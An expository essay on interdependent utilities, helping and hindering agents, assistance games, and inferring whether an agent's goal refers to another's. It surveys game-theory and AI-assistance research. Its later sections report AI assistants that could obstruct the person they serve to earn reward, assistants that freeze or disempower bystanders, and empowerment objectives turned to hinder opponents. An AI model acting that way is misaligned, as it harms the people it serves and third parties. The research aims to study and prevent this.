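When x and y are both 1, Ana's utility must be 4 more than Ben's and Ben's must be 2 more than Ana's, which is impossible. If their own payoffs were 4 and −4, both equations would mean that Ana's utility is 4 more than Ben's, so there would be infinitely many solutions. In general, when xy = 1, there are infinitely many solutions if a + xb = 0 and none otherwise. Two pure helpers are the special case in which a and b are both 0 and x and y are both 1.

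In the last row, two people with positive payoffs love each other, yet both have negative utility. If Ana's own payoff rises from 4 to 5, her utility falls from −2.67 to −3, and Ben's falls from −3.33 to −4. These numbers satisfy the equations, but affection couldn't produce them. An extra unit for Ana should raise Ben's utility by 2, which should raise Ana's by another 4, then Ben's by 8, and so on without end. The economist David Pearce used this kind of example in 1983 to argue that such solutions are unstable.

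The fourth row has a milder problem. Its solution is sensible, in that Ana gains when her own payoff rises, but errors in estimating utility grow. If she overestimates Ben's utility by 1, her own utility will be too high by 2, which makes his too low by 4 and hers, in turn, too low by 8. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, consider people who repeatedly revise their estimates in this way. For two people, small errors shrink toward zero if xy is between −1 and 1, and grow if it is above 1 or below −1.

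### Bergstrom's condition

With more than two people, checking each pair isn't enough. Suppose three people each care about the other two with strength 0.6. The product for any two of them is only 0.36, so each pair passes the check. But adding the three equations shows that total utility equals the sum of their own payoffs plus 1.2 times total utility. Total utility must then be −5 times the sum of their payoffs, which is the same absurdity as before. With strength 0.4, the factor is 0.8, and total utility is 5 times the sum of their payoffs.

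Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of *dominant-diagonal* matrices to study when a system like this gives each person a unique utility for every way of distributing goods. If we move all the utilities to the left of the equations, Ana's becomes U_A − xU_B = a. The numbers multiplying the utilities form a matrix with a row for each person, and the 1s that multiply people's own utilities lie along its diagonal. The matrix has a dominant diagonal if, in each row, the diagonal number is larger than the sum of the others, ignoring minus signs. This means that the strengths of each person's feelings about everyone else must add up to less than 1.

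We can change the units in which we measure each person's utility before applying the test. Suppose x = 3 and y = 0.2, so Ana seems to care too much to pass. If we measure her utility in units four times as large, x becomes 0.75 and y becomes 0.8, and the system passes. For two people, suitable units exist whenever xy is between −1 and 1.

The condition guarantees that the equations have exactly one solution, whatever people's own payoffs are, and that small estimation errors die out. If nobody hates anyone, it also guarantees that a rise in one person's own payoff never makes anyone worse off. Bergstrom extends the theory to infinitely many people, so he can study families in which every generation cares about its parents as well as its children.

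### Games of love and hate

Once the equations have a definite solution, we can ask how such people will behave. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, study games in which each player's utility depends only on the player's own action and the other players' utilities. So Ben's action can affect Ana's utility only through its effect on his own.

The players don't need to have feelings about each other. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, firms decide whether to adopt industrial methods. Each firm's profits add to national income, which increases demand for every other firm's products, so each firm gains from the others' profits, however they earn them.

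Ray and Vohra allow utilities to depend on each other in almost any way, including love at some levels and hate at others. They call a system *coherent* if it meets two conditions for every combination of actions:

- *Uniqueness*: exactly one set of utilities solves the equations. This excludes two people whose utilities are each the square root of the other's, since both could be at 0 or both at 1.
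- *Boundedness*: if we start from large enough utilities, positive or negative, and use the equations to work out everyone's utility again, the largest number gets smaller. This excludes feelings that feed on each other without limit.

The system must also remain coherent if we hold some players' utilities fixed, which Ray and Vohra call *subcoherence*. In addition, a small change in one player's utility must never make another player's utility jump. Ray and Vohra prove that under these conditions every Nash equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other combination of actions would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

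This is surprising, because people who ignore their effects on others usually produce outcomes that could be better for everyone. We can see why in the linear system with xy < 1. Suppose Ana's action affects only her own payoff a, and Ben's affects only b. By the formula for U_A, Ana does best by maximizing a, and Ben likewise does best by maximizing b. So in equilibrium neither a nor b can go any higher.

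Suppose another pair of actions raised Ana's utility by p and Ben's by q, both positive. Since a can't have risen, Ana's gain must come from Ben's, so p is at most xq. Similarly, q is at most yp. Because p and q are positive, x and y must be too, so p is at most xyp, which is impossible if xy is less than 1. If only Ana gained, q would be 0, so p couldn't be positive.

The general proof for two players is similar. Ray and Vohra first show that an action benefits a player exactly when it would do so if everyone else's utility stayed the same. They then suppose that another pair of actions would be better for both players, and show that the equations for those actions would have a second solution, which contradicts uniqueness. For larger games, they remove players by holding their utilities fixed until the problem becomes trivial, which requires subcoherence. They also construct a three-player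 game that meets every condition except subcoherence and has an inefficient equilibrium.

If the players feel only affection, one combination of utilities is at least as good for everyone as any other, and every equilibrium reaches it. This isn't obvious, since people who want the same thing can often get stuck with a worse result when nobody wants to change first.

### What the conditions exclude

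The prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium that is worse for both players than mutual cooperation, so it can't be a game of love and hate. Intuitively, each prisoner suffers from what the other does, not from how well off the other is. But Ray and Vohra show that we can write the dilemma, and most other games, as if utilities depended only on utilities. In their version, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1.

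The linear system can reproduce these numbers. Let x and y both be −2, and let a player's own payoff be 9 for cooperating and 6 for defecting. If both defect, each has a utility of 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. If only Ana defects, she has 6 − 2 × 1 = 4 and Ben has 9 − 2 × 4 = 1. But xy is 4, so the system isn't bounded, and a player gains by reducing their own payoff. Ray and Vohra find another version that is coherent, but its utilities jump. Their theorem implies that no version can avoid both faults.

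In Ray and Vohra's example of the same kind of hatred, Hatfield and McCoy each like whiskey but hate each other with strength 2. In the only equilibrium, neither drinks any and both have a utility of 0. If both drank as much as they could, each would have a utility of 1/3. Ray and Vohra defend coherence for some situations in which people really respond only to each other's utilities, and they don't conclude that feelings like these are impossible.

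The theorem also excludes most of what helpers and hinderers do, because it assumes that people can please or annoy each other only by doing well or badly themselves. When Ana writes a letter and the world ends in state 3, she directly changes whether Ben gets what he wants, however the result affects her.

Sharing a fixed supply causes a similar problem. Heifetz and colleagues consider two people who divide a single good and can't trade, and they assume that the benefit of each extra portion declines in a particular way. If Ana has 90% of the good, Ben has 10%, and each cares about the other with strength 0.5, both would be happier if Ana gave Ben some of hers. Her share limits his, so his utility depends on her consumption as well as on her utility.

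### Equilibrium without a complete game

Ray and Vohra need a definite utility for every combination of actions, including those that nobody would choose. Heifetz and colleagues need the equations to work only for the actions people choose. In their *affective equilibrium*, each person chooses the best action while taking the others' utilities as given, and the resulting utilities are the ones everybody expected.

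An affective equilibrium requires less knowledge from the players than a standard game does. Suppose Ben cares about Ana, and Ana and Carla care about each other. If we solve the equations for every combination of actions, Ben's utility depends on what Carla does, and a standard game represents him as taking this into account, even though he may never have heard of Carla. In an affective equilibrium, he only needs to know how happy Ana is.

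Heifetz and colleagues prove that every affective equilibrium is Pareto optimal if utilities change smoothly and feelings don't reinforce each other too strongly. Their condition is that, however everyone's beliefs about each other's utilities shift, at least one person's resulting utility fails to confirm the shift. In the linear system for two people, this requires only that xy be less than 1. The condition therefore allows the helper with x = 2 to face a hinderer with y = −2, a pairing that Ray and Vohra's boundedness condition excludes because both feelings have magnitudes greater than 1.

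The condition doesn't guarantee a solution for every pair of actions. In one of their examples, each person's concern for the other is always below 1 but approaches 1 as the other becomes happier. Most pairs of actions have one solution, but one pair has none because each person's utility would have to be slightly higher than the other's, however high both were. That pair consists of the actions both people like best, so there is no affective equilibrium either.

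### Cutting the circle

We don't need simultaneous equations if each person cares only about the other's own payoff. Ana has U_A = a + xb, and Ben has U_B = b + ya. In *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (2020), Simon, Saari and Keller call this *specific altruism*, as opposed to *general altruism*, in which each person cares about everything the other cares about. They report that David Bell and Ralph Keeney recommended the specific kind in 2009, to avoid double-counting benefits and making endless comparisons.

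With a = 4, b = 2 and x = y = 0.5, specific altruism gives Ana 5 and Ben 4, instead of 6.67 and 5.33. Both numbers have been multiplied by 1 − xy, which is 0.75 here. As a participant in the online discussion points out, multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change anyone's preferences. The two versions therefore lead to the same choices whenever xy is less than 1. When xy is more than 1, the factor is negative, so the two versions rank options in opposite orders.

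Simon and colleagues nevertheless prefer general altruism as a starting point. If two friends go out to dinner, each may care about the other's whole experience of the evening, including the pleasure the other takes in their friend's enjoyment. It may also be easier to say how much we care about a friend's overall well-being than about one part of it. Simon and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, we can convert general altruism into the specific kind.

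A helper can avoid the circularity by adopting only the goals a person has apart from other agents' goals, but this fails if the person has none. If Ben wants the world to end in {1,2} and also wants Ana to fail, a helper can aim for {1,2} and ignore the rest. But if he only wants Ana to fail, the helper has no goal to adopt.

Another possibility is to stop after a fixed number of steps, like the levels of goals we used to avoid self-reference. According to Ray and Vohra, Paul Samuelson suggested a sequence of this kind in 1981. A person's first-order utility depends only on what that person consumes, second-order utility depends on everyone's first-order utility, third-order utility depends on the person's own consumption and the others' second-order utility, and so on. For a = 4 and b = 2, the linear system gives:

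| Order | U_A and U_B if x = y = 0.5 | U_A and U_B if x = y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Second | 5 and 4 | 8 and 10 |
| Third | 6 and 4.5 | 24 and 18 |
| Fourth | 6.25 and 5 | 40 and 50 |
| Solving the equations | 6.67 and 5.33 | −2.67 and −3.33 |

When x and y are 0.5, each step brings the utilities closer to the solution. When they are 2, the utilities grow without limit. Stopping at any finite order still gives a definite answer, and it is more believable than the solution, which implies that good fortune makes two devoted friends miserable.

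But the stopping point can affect what people choose. Suppose x and y are 0.5, and Ana can give up 0.45 of her own payoff to raise Ben's by 1. Her second-order utility rises by 0.05, so by that measure she should do it. Her third-order utility falls by about 0.06, because it also includes Ben's sympathy for her loss. Her fourth-order utility rises by about 0.06, because it also includes his pleasure at her pleasure in his gain. In the online discussion, Richard Kennaway proposes stopping after one or two rounds but sees no principled way to choose between them.

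With all-or-nothing goals, the goals of a helper and a hinderer keep changing forever. Suppose Ana starts out wanting {1,2}. Ben wants her to fail, so he wants {3,4}. Ana wants to help him, so she now wants {3,4} too, and Ben switches to {1,2}. Ana follows him, and the cycle repeats. If the world ends in state 2, whether we say that Ana succeeded depends on where we stop the cycle.

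## How can an agent help or hinder someone whose goal it does not know?

Suppose again that Ben wants {1,2}, {1,3} or {4}, and that none of these goals refers to Ana. She doesn't know which he has, so she has no fixed set of states to aim for. She can still choose the state that gives her the best chance of success, try to find out more, or do something that helps or hinders him whichever goal he has.

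### Weighing the end states by belief

Suppose Ana thinks Ben's goal is {1,2} with probability 0.5, {1,3} with probability 0.3 and {4} with probability 0.2. State 1 belongs to the first two goals, so by her estimate it satisfies him with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

| End state | Probability that it satisfies Ben | Probability that it frustrates Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
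| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If Ana can bring about any of the four states, she should choose state 1 as a helper and state 4 as a hinderer, and in either role she succeeds with probability 0.8. If she could learn Ben's goal first, she would always succeed, so learning it would raise her probability of success by 0.2 in both roles.

Each column of the table is an ordinary utility function, but it holds only for Ana's present beliefs, so it is consistent with the earlier proof that no fixed utility function describes her goal. If she learns that Ben doesn't want {4}, the four states become worth 1, 0.625, 0.375 and 0 to her as a helper. If she learns that he does, they become worth 0, 0, 0 and 1, which reverses her ranking of states 1 and 4.

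Ana would also be wrong to treat the numbers as what she ultimately cares about. If state 1 had a fixed worth of 0.8 to her, nothing Ben told her could change it, and she would have no reason to ask him anything. Learning his goal is useful to her only because she keeps her goal rule and recalculates the numbers when her beliefs change.

### What a question is worth

If asking a question changes only what Ana knows, it can't lower the expected value of her best choice, because after any answer she can still do what she would have done without asking. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* and trace it to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. The assumption is reasonable if Ana is helping Ben, but if she is hindering him, her questions may put him on his guard.

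Some questions don't improve a helper's chance of success. Suppose Ana is a helper and can ask Ben one yes-or-no question. Asking "Do you want {4}?" raises her chance by the full 0.2, from 0.8 to 1, because she can choose state 4 if he says yes and state 1 if he says no. Asking "Do you want {1,2}?" leaves it at 0.8, because state 1 is her best choice either way. If he says yes, state 1 satisfies his goal, and if he says no, {1,3} is still likelier than {4}.

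The question about {1,2} is worthless to a helper, yet by the usual measure it gives her more information than the question about {4}. Its two answers are equally likely, so it provides one bit rather than about 0.72. It is worth 0.2 to a hinderer, because either answer lets her choose a state outside Ben's goal. If he says he wants {1,2}, she can choose state 3 or 4, and if he says he doesn't, she can choose state 2, which is in neither of his other possible goals.

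Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built this reasoning into REVOIR, a language-model assistant. When a request is ambiguous, REVOIR lists several things the user might mean and predicts how the user would answer various questions. It asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its work enough to justify asking. In one test, it planned cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. An assistant trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

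REVOIR was also compared with a version that chose questions by how much information they would provide. On ambiguous factual questions, with a small language model, REVOIR reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 after asking an average of 5.6 questions. The other version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, because a correction would give it much of the information it would otherwise have asked for.

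REVOIR can miss useful questions because it looks only one question ahead. Suppose Ana, the helper, can ask "Do you want {1,2}?" and "Do you want {1,3}?" but can't ask about {4}. The two answers together would reveal Ben's goal, but neither is useful alone, so an assistant that looks one question ahead would ask neither question.

People seem to see some value in waiting before they help. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) studied 80 pairs of people playing a game with colored blocks. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to a particular room, and the other could help by moving a block, or pass. Helpers passed on more than 40% of their first turns and less often later, once they had seen more of their partner's moves.

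Kumar and Steyvers's basic model of a helper multiplies the usefulness of each move under each goal by the probability of that goal, as in our table. It counts passing as neither useful nor harmful. In one sample position it passes with probability only 0.001, because it assigns no value to learning more. A second model is more likely to pass when the two most likely goals are close in probability, and in the same position it passes with probability 0.976.

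### Assistance games

Questions aren't the only way to learn. Ana can also watch what Ben does and help him at the same time. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard formal model of this, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world, and the game consists of:

- a set S of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
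- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, is the true one, and only the human observes it;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives both players the same reward for the state s and their actions a_H and a_R;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
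- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

If Ben is the human and Ana is the robot, θ is Ben's goal, and both receive a reward of 1 if the world ends in a state that achieves it. The robot therefore has a helper's goal in the de dicto sense. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that copied the human's goals would want coffee for itself, whereas a robot in an assistance game wants the human to get whatever the human wants. It becomes better at providing this as it learns what that is.

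They prove that finding the best pair of strategies is equivalent to a planning problem for a single agent who can't see everything. The number of hidden states in this problem is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. For Ana and Ben this gives 4 × 3 = 12 states, which are the same pairs we used to enlarge the world state. The robot needs only the current state and its beliefs about θ, not a memory of everything that has happened. Once it has no more chances to learn, it should maximize the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by its beliefs, as Ana does when she chooses from the table.

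Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, while one of each is worth 1. But after seeing two staples, the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9. After seeing one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, although someone working alone would do better to make two staples.

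Ben has no such reason to teach a hinderer, and he may try to hide his goal. A hinderer who learns by watching must therefore rely on what Ben can't avoid revealing.

A robot can also learn too little from a person who is willing to teach it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were working alone reasons that this move was certain if the person wanted the first shape and had probability ½ if they wanted the second. The move therefore doubles the robot's odds in favor of the first shape.

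If the robot initially gave the first shape a probability of b, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot puts the next block on top and completes the wrong shape. A block on top wouldn't have helped either, because the robot would then have added one at the side. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing the person does can stop it from building that shape.

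Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that expects people to choose moves partly for what they communicate. Someone who wanted the second shape could show this by putting a block on top, so the robot takes a block at the side as a request for the first. In games that meet certain conditions, this lets the person convey any goal with a single move, whatever the robot believed at the start. Language can help too. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) found that observers inferred a team's goal faster and with less uncertainty when they were given the team's spoken instructions as well as its actions.

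### Larger assistance games

Early experiments with assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) designed one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which a person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. When trained with a standard trial-and-error method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward.

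The AssistanceZero method separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

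These results depended on a realistic model of the person. Models that assumed nearly perfect play built houses much faster than real people do and predicted people's moves poorly. The best models combined planning with imitation of recorded players. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

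*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well two players can learn to cooperate without a shared language. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. With 20 possible preferences, 20 human actions and 20 responses, there are 20⁴⁰, or about 10⁵², pairs of strategies, which is far too many to check.

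Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most experts doubt. The 63% guarantee holds even if preferences change between rounds, but not if an adversary chooses them in response to the players' actions.

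### Giving the other agent more choice

A helper can avoid inferring the goal by leaving the decision to the person who knows it. Suppose Ana can't choose the end state but can decide which states remain available to Ben, who then picks one.

| States left open | Number of states | Probability that Ben can achieve his goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1, 4 | 2 | 1 |
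| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 1 |

If she leaves every state open, Ben is sure to succeed, even if she never learns what he wanted. If she has to close some states, the number left open is an unreliable measure of his chance of success. Leaving states 1 and 4 open gives him a better chance than leaving states 1, 2 and 3 open. The number is equally unreliable for someone trying to hinder him, because leaving only state 1 open gives Ben four times the chance of success that leaving only state 4 open does.

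In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, without telling them what the leader wanted. The researchers measured choice in three ways. The first counts the states the leader can reach within a given number of steps. The second measures how evenly the leader's probable future is spread over different states, so states it will almost never reach count for little. The third and simplest measures only how varied the leader's next action is likely to be.

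In one experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the leader needed to pass through a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand there. In another, two agents had to approach an apple from different sides at the same time to collect it, and the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that received the leader's reward. The researchers suggest that this was because the leader's choices change at every step, which gives the helpers constant feedback, while the leader is caught only occasionally.

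The method failed when the leader's apple was at the end of a corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because positions inside the corridor offer few choices. Looking further ahead solved this problem, but it may not help when someone wants an outcome that permanently reduces their choices.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having the child. Similarly, someone who asks a friend to hide the cigarettes wants fewer options.

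Myers and colleagues measure a person's *empowerment*, which is how much their actions influence what happens later. Formally, it is the information that the person's current action provides about future states, so it is zero if every action leads to the same future. They tested their method with a simulated cook in the video game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, the cook scored 91 with their assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's reward.

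They also prove that, under certain conditions, more empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. One condition is that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states. Ben's case doesn't meet this condition, because Ana thinks he is four times as likely to be satisfied with state 1 as with state 4. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticizes the usual measure of empowerment for ignoring whether people can achieve their goals and how imperfectly they plan. It proposes an objective based on the goals people might have and a model of how they would act on each. This objective is closer to the last column of our table than to a count of open states.

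In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025) applied the idea to language models. They trained programming assistants to increase a programmer's influence over the result, partly by leaving important decisions to the programmer. On difficult problems, these assistants increased simulated programmers' success rate by an average of 192% compared with assistants trained by imitation.

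An agent can use the same methods to hinder someone by changing only the sign of the objective, as Myers and colleagues point out. They add that people could use this to handicap political opponents.

### Blocking steps that several goals need

A hinderer can also look for a step that Ben must take whichever goal he has. In 1981, Jaime Carbonell studied planning against an opponent, which he called *counterplanning*. In 2018, Pozanco and colleagues published a method that first infers the opponent's goal from its actions, then tries to block one of that goal's landmarks. Their later anticipatory method, from the earlier example of the police and the terrorist, starts acting while several goals are still possible.

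Suppose Ben needs a van to reach state 1, 2 or 3, but can reach state 4 on foot. If Ana borrows the van, she stops him with probability 0.8, the same as if she brought about state 4 herself. If he needs his house key to reach any of the four states, taking the key would stop him for certain. But if she has a 90% chance of reaching the van before he does and a 60% chance of reaching the key before he does, the van is the better target, with a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of stopping him, compared with 0.6 for the key.

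This strategy suits hinderers better than helpers. Every plan for a goal includes all of its landmarks, so blocking any one of them defeats the goal. Providing one usually leaves other steps to complete. If Ana lends Ben a van, he still has to load it and drive. A helper can still save time by starting with steps that most candidate goals share. Laidlaw and colleagues note that an assistant needs to know very little about a house to help dig its foundation, but needs specific information to add the final decorations.

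Blocking fails if Ben has an option Ana doesn't know about, such as a neighbor's van. It can also do more harm than Ana's success is worth, because other people may need the same step that many of Ben's plans share.

### Time, missing goals and bystanders

The best strategy depends partly on how long Ana can wait. Suppose she could become certain of Ben's goal by watching him, but with probability q it would then be too late to act on it. She succeeds with probability 1 − q if she waits and 0.8 if she acts now, so she should wait only if q is less than 0.2. She can leave Ben's options open without waiting, but this works only if he can use them, so keeping a road open won't help him if he can't drive.

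Ana may also have left Ben's real goal, say {2,3}, off her list. If she gave this goal a probability of zero at the start, no evidence can raise that probability, because updating multiplies it by how well the goal explains what she sees. Leaving all four states open would still help him, and taking the van would still stop him, since neither depends on her having thought of {2,3}.

Helping one person can hinder another whose goal the helper never considers. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. For each of four kinds of assistant, they generated 100 layouts and checked whether the bystander had less influence over future states than with an assistant that acted at random.

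Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96% of layouts, with the highest rate among those that could freeze the bystander for three steps. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The assistants that maximized empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculations already allowed for a bystander who moved at random.

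Yang and colleagues also trained assistants to increase the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. They tested the assistants in 106 layouts where an assistant that considered only the user had harmed the bystander. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of the layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals.

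## How can an observer tell that an agent's goal refers to someone else's?

Suppose Ben's goal is {1,2} and an onlooker sees Ana steer the world to state 3. She may be a hinderer, or she may just hate the road that would run past her house in states 1 and 2. Either way she wants {3,4}, so the onlooker can't tell which is true from the states she aims for as long as Ben's goal stays the same. Ben has a reason to find out, because if his goal changed, only a hinderer would change hers to block the new one.

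### Changing Ben's goal

The two Anas want different things once Ben's goal changes. If he now wants {1,3}, the Ana who hates the road still wants {3,4}, but the Ana who wants to hinder Ben now wants {2,4}.

| Ben's goal | Goal set if Ana hates the road | Goal set if Ana is a hinderer | End states that satisfy only one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | {3,4} | {3,4} | none |
| {1,3} | {3,4} | {2,4} | 2, 3 |
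| {4} | {3,4} | {1,2,3} | 1, 2, 4 |

The change doesn't always settle the matter. When Ben wants {1,3}, state 4 satisfies Ana whether she is a hinderer or hates the road, so an onlooker learns nothing from seeing her choose it. States 2 and 3 are informative, even if Ana makes mistakes. Suppose she can bring about any of the four states and picks one in her goal set 90% of the time, with no preference among the states inside the set or among those outside it. She then picks state 2 with probability 0.45 if she is a hinderer and 0.05 if she hates the road. An onlooker who began with even odds and sees her pick state 2 should be 90% sure that she is a hinderer. The best test would be for Ben to want {3,4}, because a hinderer would then want {1,2} and no state would fit both explanations.

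The test works only if Ana knows that Ben has changed his mind and if nothing else she cares about changes at the same time. Suppose Ben switches to {1,3} because the council has moved the road, which would now pass Ana's house in states 1 and 3. Ana then wants {2,4} whether she hates the road or wants to hinder Ben.

Two observations are also far from enough to identify a whole goal rule. There are 4,096 possible rules. If the onlooker somehow learns that Ana's rule returns {3,4} for {1,2}, 256 remain, and learning that it returns {2,4} for {1,3} leaves 16. One of these is the hinderer's rule. Under another, Ana helps Ben if he wants {4} and hinders him otherwise. An onlooker who concludes that Ana is a hinderer is assuming that simple rules are more likely than odd ones.

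### Reasoning backwards from actions

An onlooker usually can't change Ben's goal and may not know what it is. The standard method for such cases is *inverse planning*, which means inferring an agent's goal by asking which goal would make its actions reasonable.

Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions*, describes an observer who starts with a list of goal sets the agent might have and crosses out those that the agent's actions so far wouldn't sensibly serve. In Lang's example, someone starts at A and walks between lettered points on a map. The shortest route to E goes through C. If the walker goes to F first, an observer who assumes that people take the shortest route will cross out E, but one who assumes only that people take no pointless steps will keep it, because a longer route to E goes through F. So what an observer can infer about the walker's goal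 depends on how well the observer thinks the walker plans.

Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), replace the crossing-out with probabilities and include goals that refer to other goals. In their model, a *simple agent* wants something in the world, such as to reach a flower, and treats other agents as if they moved more or less at random. A *complex agent* may also want to reach the flower, but it may instead want to help or hinder another agent, and it predicts the other's moves by working out how the other would plan. If a complex agent j is helping or hindering a simple agent i, its reward is

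R_j = ρ E[R_i] − c,

where E[R_i] is the reward that j expects i to get and c is the cost of j's own action. The number ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and its size measures how much j cares about i compared with its own effort. The formula is a goal rule with numbers in place of sets, since R_j changes whenever R_i does. The two rewards don't depend on each other in a circle, because a simple agent's reward never refers to anyone else's.

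The agents' reasoning about each other could still go on without end, so Ullman and colleagues stop it at the first level. Agent A can consider how B reasons about A's goals and actions, but not how B reasons about A's reasoning about B.

The observer assumes that agents usually choose good actions but sometimes slip. If Q is the total reward an agent can expect after taking an action, the probability that it takes the action is proportional to exp(βQ). Ullman and colleagues set β to 2, so an action worth 1 more than another is about seven times as likely. The observer then uses Bayes' rule:

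P(goals | actions) ∝ P(actions | goals) × P(goals).

A set of goals becomes more probable if it would have made the observed actions likely. The observer has to infer both agents' goals together because neither is known. Suppose a large agent pushes a small one toward a flower, and the small one might want either the flower or a tree. Let the probability of the push be 0.8 if it suits the large agent's goal and 0.2 if it doesn't. We can't tell from the push alone whether the large agent is trying to help or hinder, because the push helps the small agent if it wants the flower and hinders it if it wants the tree.

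Now suppose we see the small agent take a step toward the flower, a step it would take with probability 0.8 if it wanted the flower and 0.2 if it wanted the tree. The probability that the large agent is helping rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A second such step raises it to about 0.76. This happens even though the large agent has done nothing new, because we have learned more about the small agent's goal, which the large agent's goal refers to.

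### Adults watching a maze

Ullman and colleagues tested the model on 20 adults, who watched short animations of two agents, Large and Small, in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. Large could push Small, and in half of the 24 scenarios it could also push a boulder. Small could push neither Large nor a boulder, and about 40% of its moves failed. The researchers showed each animation in full and also stopped at three earlier points, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip, participants said whether Large wanted the flower, wanted the tree, was helping Small or was hindering it.

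The researchers compared the inverse-planning model with one that used ten visual cues, such as how far Large had just moved and whether it was getting closer to Small. The table shows the correlation between each model's outputs and people's judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judgments compared | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
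| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Telling helping from hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The overall scores are close. The cue model did better on the flower and tree goals but much worse at telling helping from hindering, as we should expect if helping and hindering have no fixed appearance. Large can help by pushing Small, moving a boulder or stepping aside, and a push can help or hinder depending on where Small wants to go. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the cue model to the scenarios without boulders and tested it on those with boulders, its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.42. After the full animations, the inverse-planning model and the participants favoured the same goal in 23 of the 24 scenarios.

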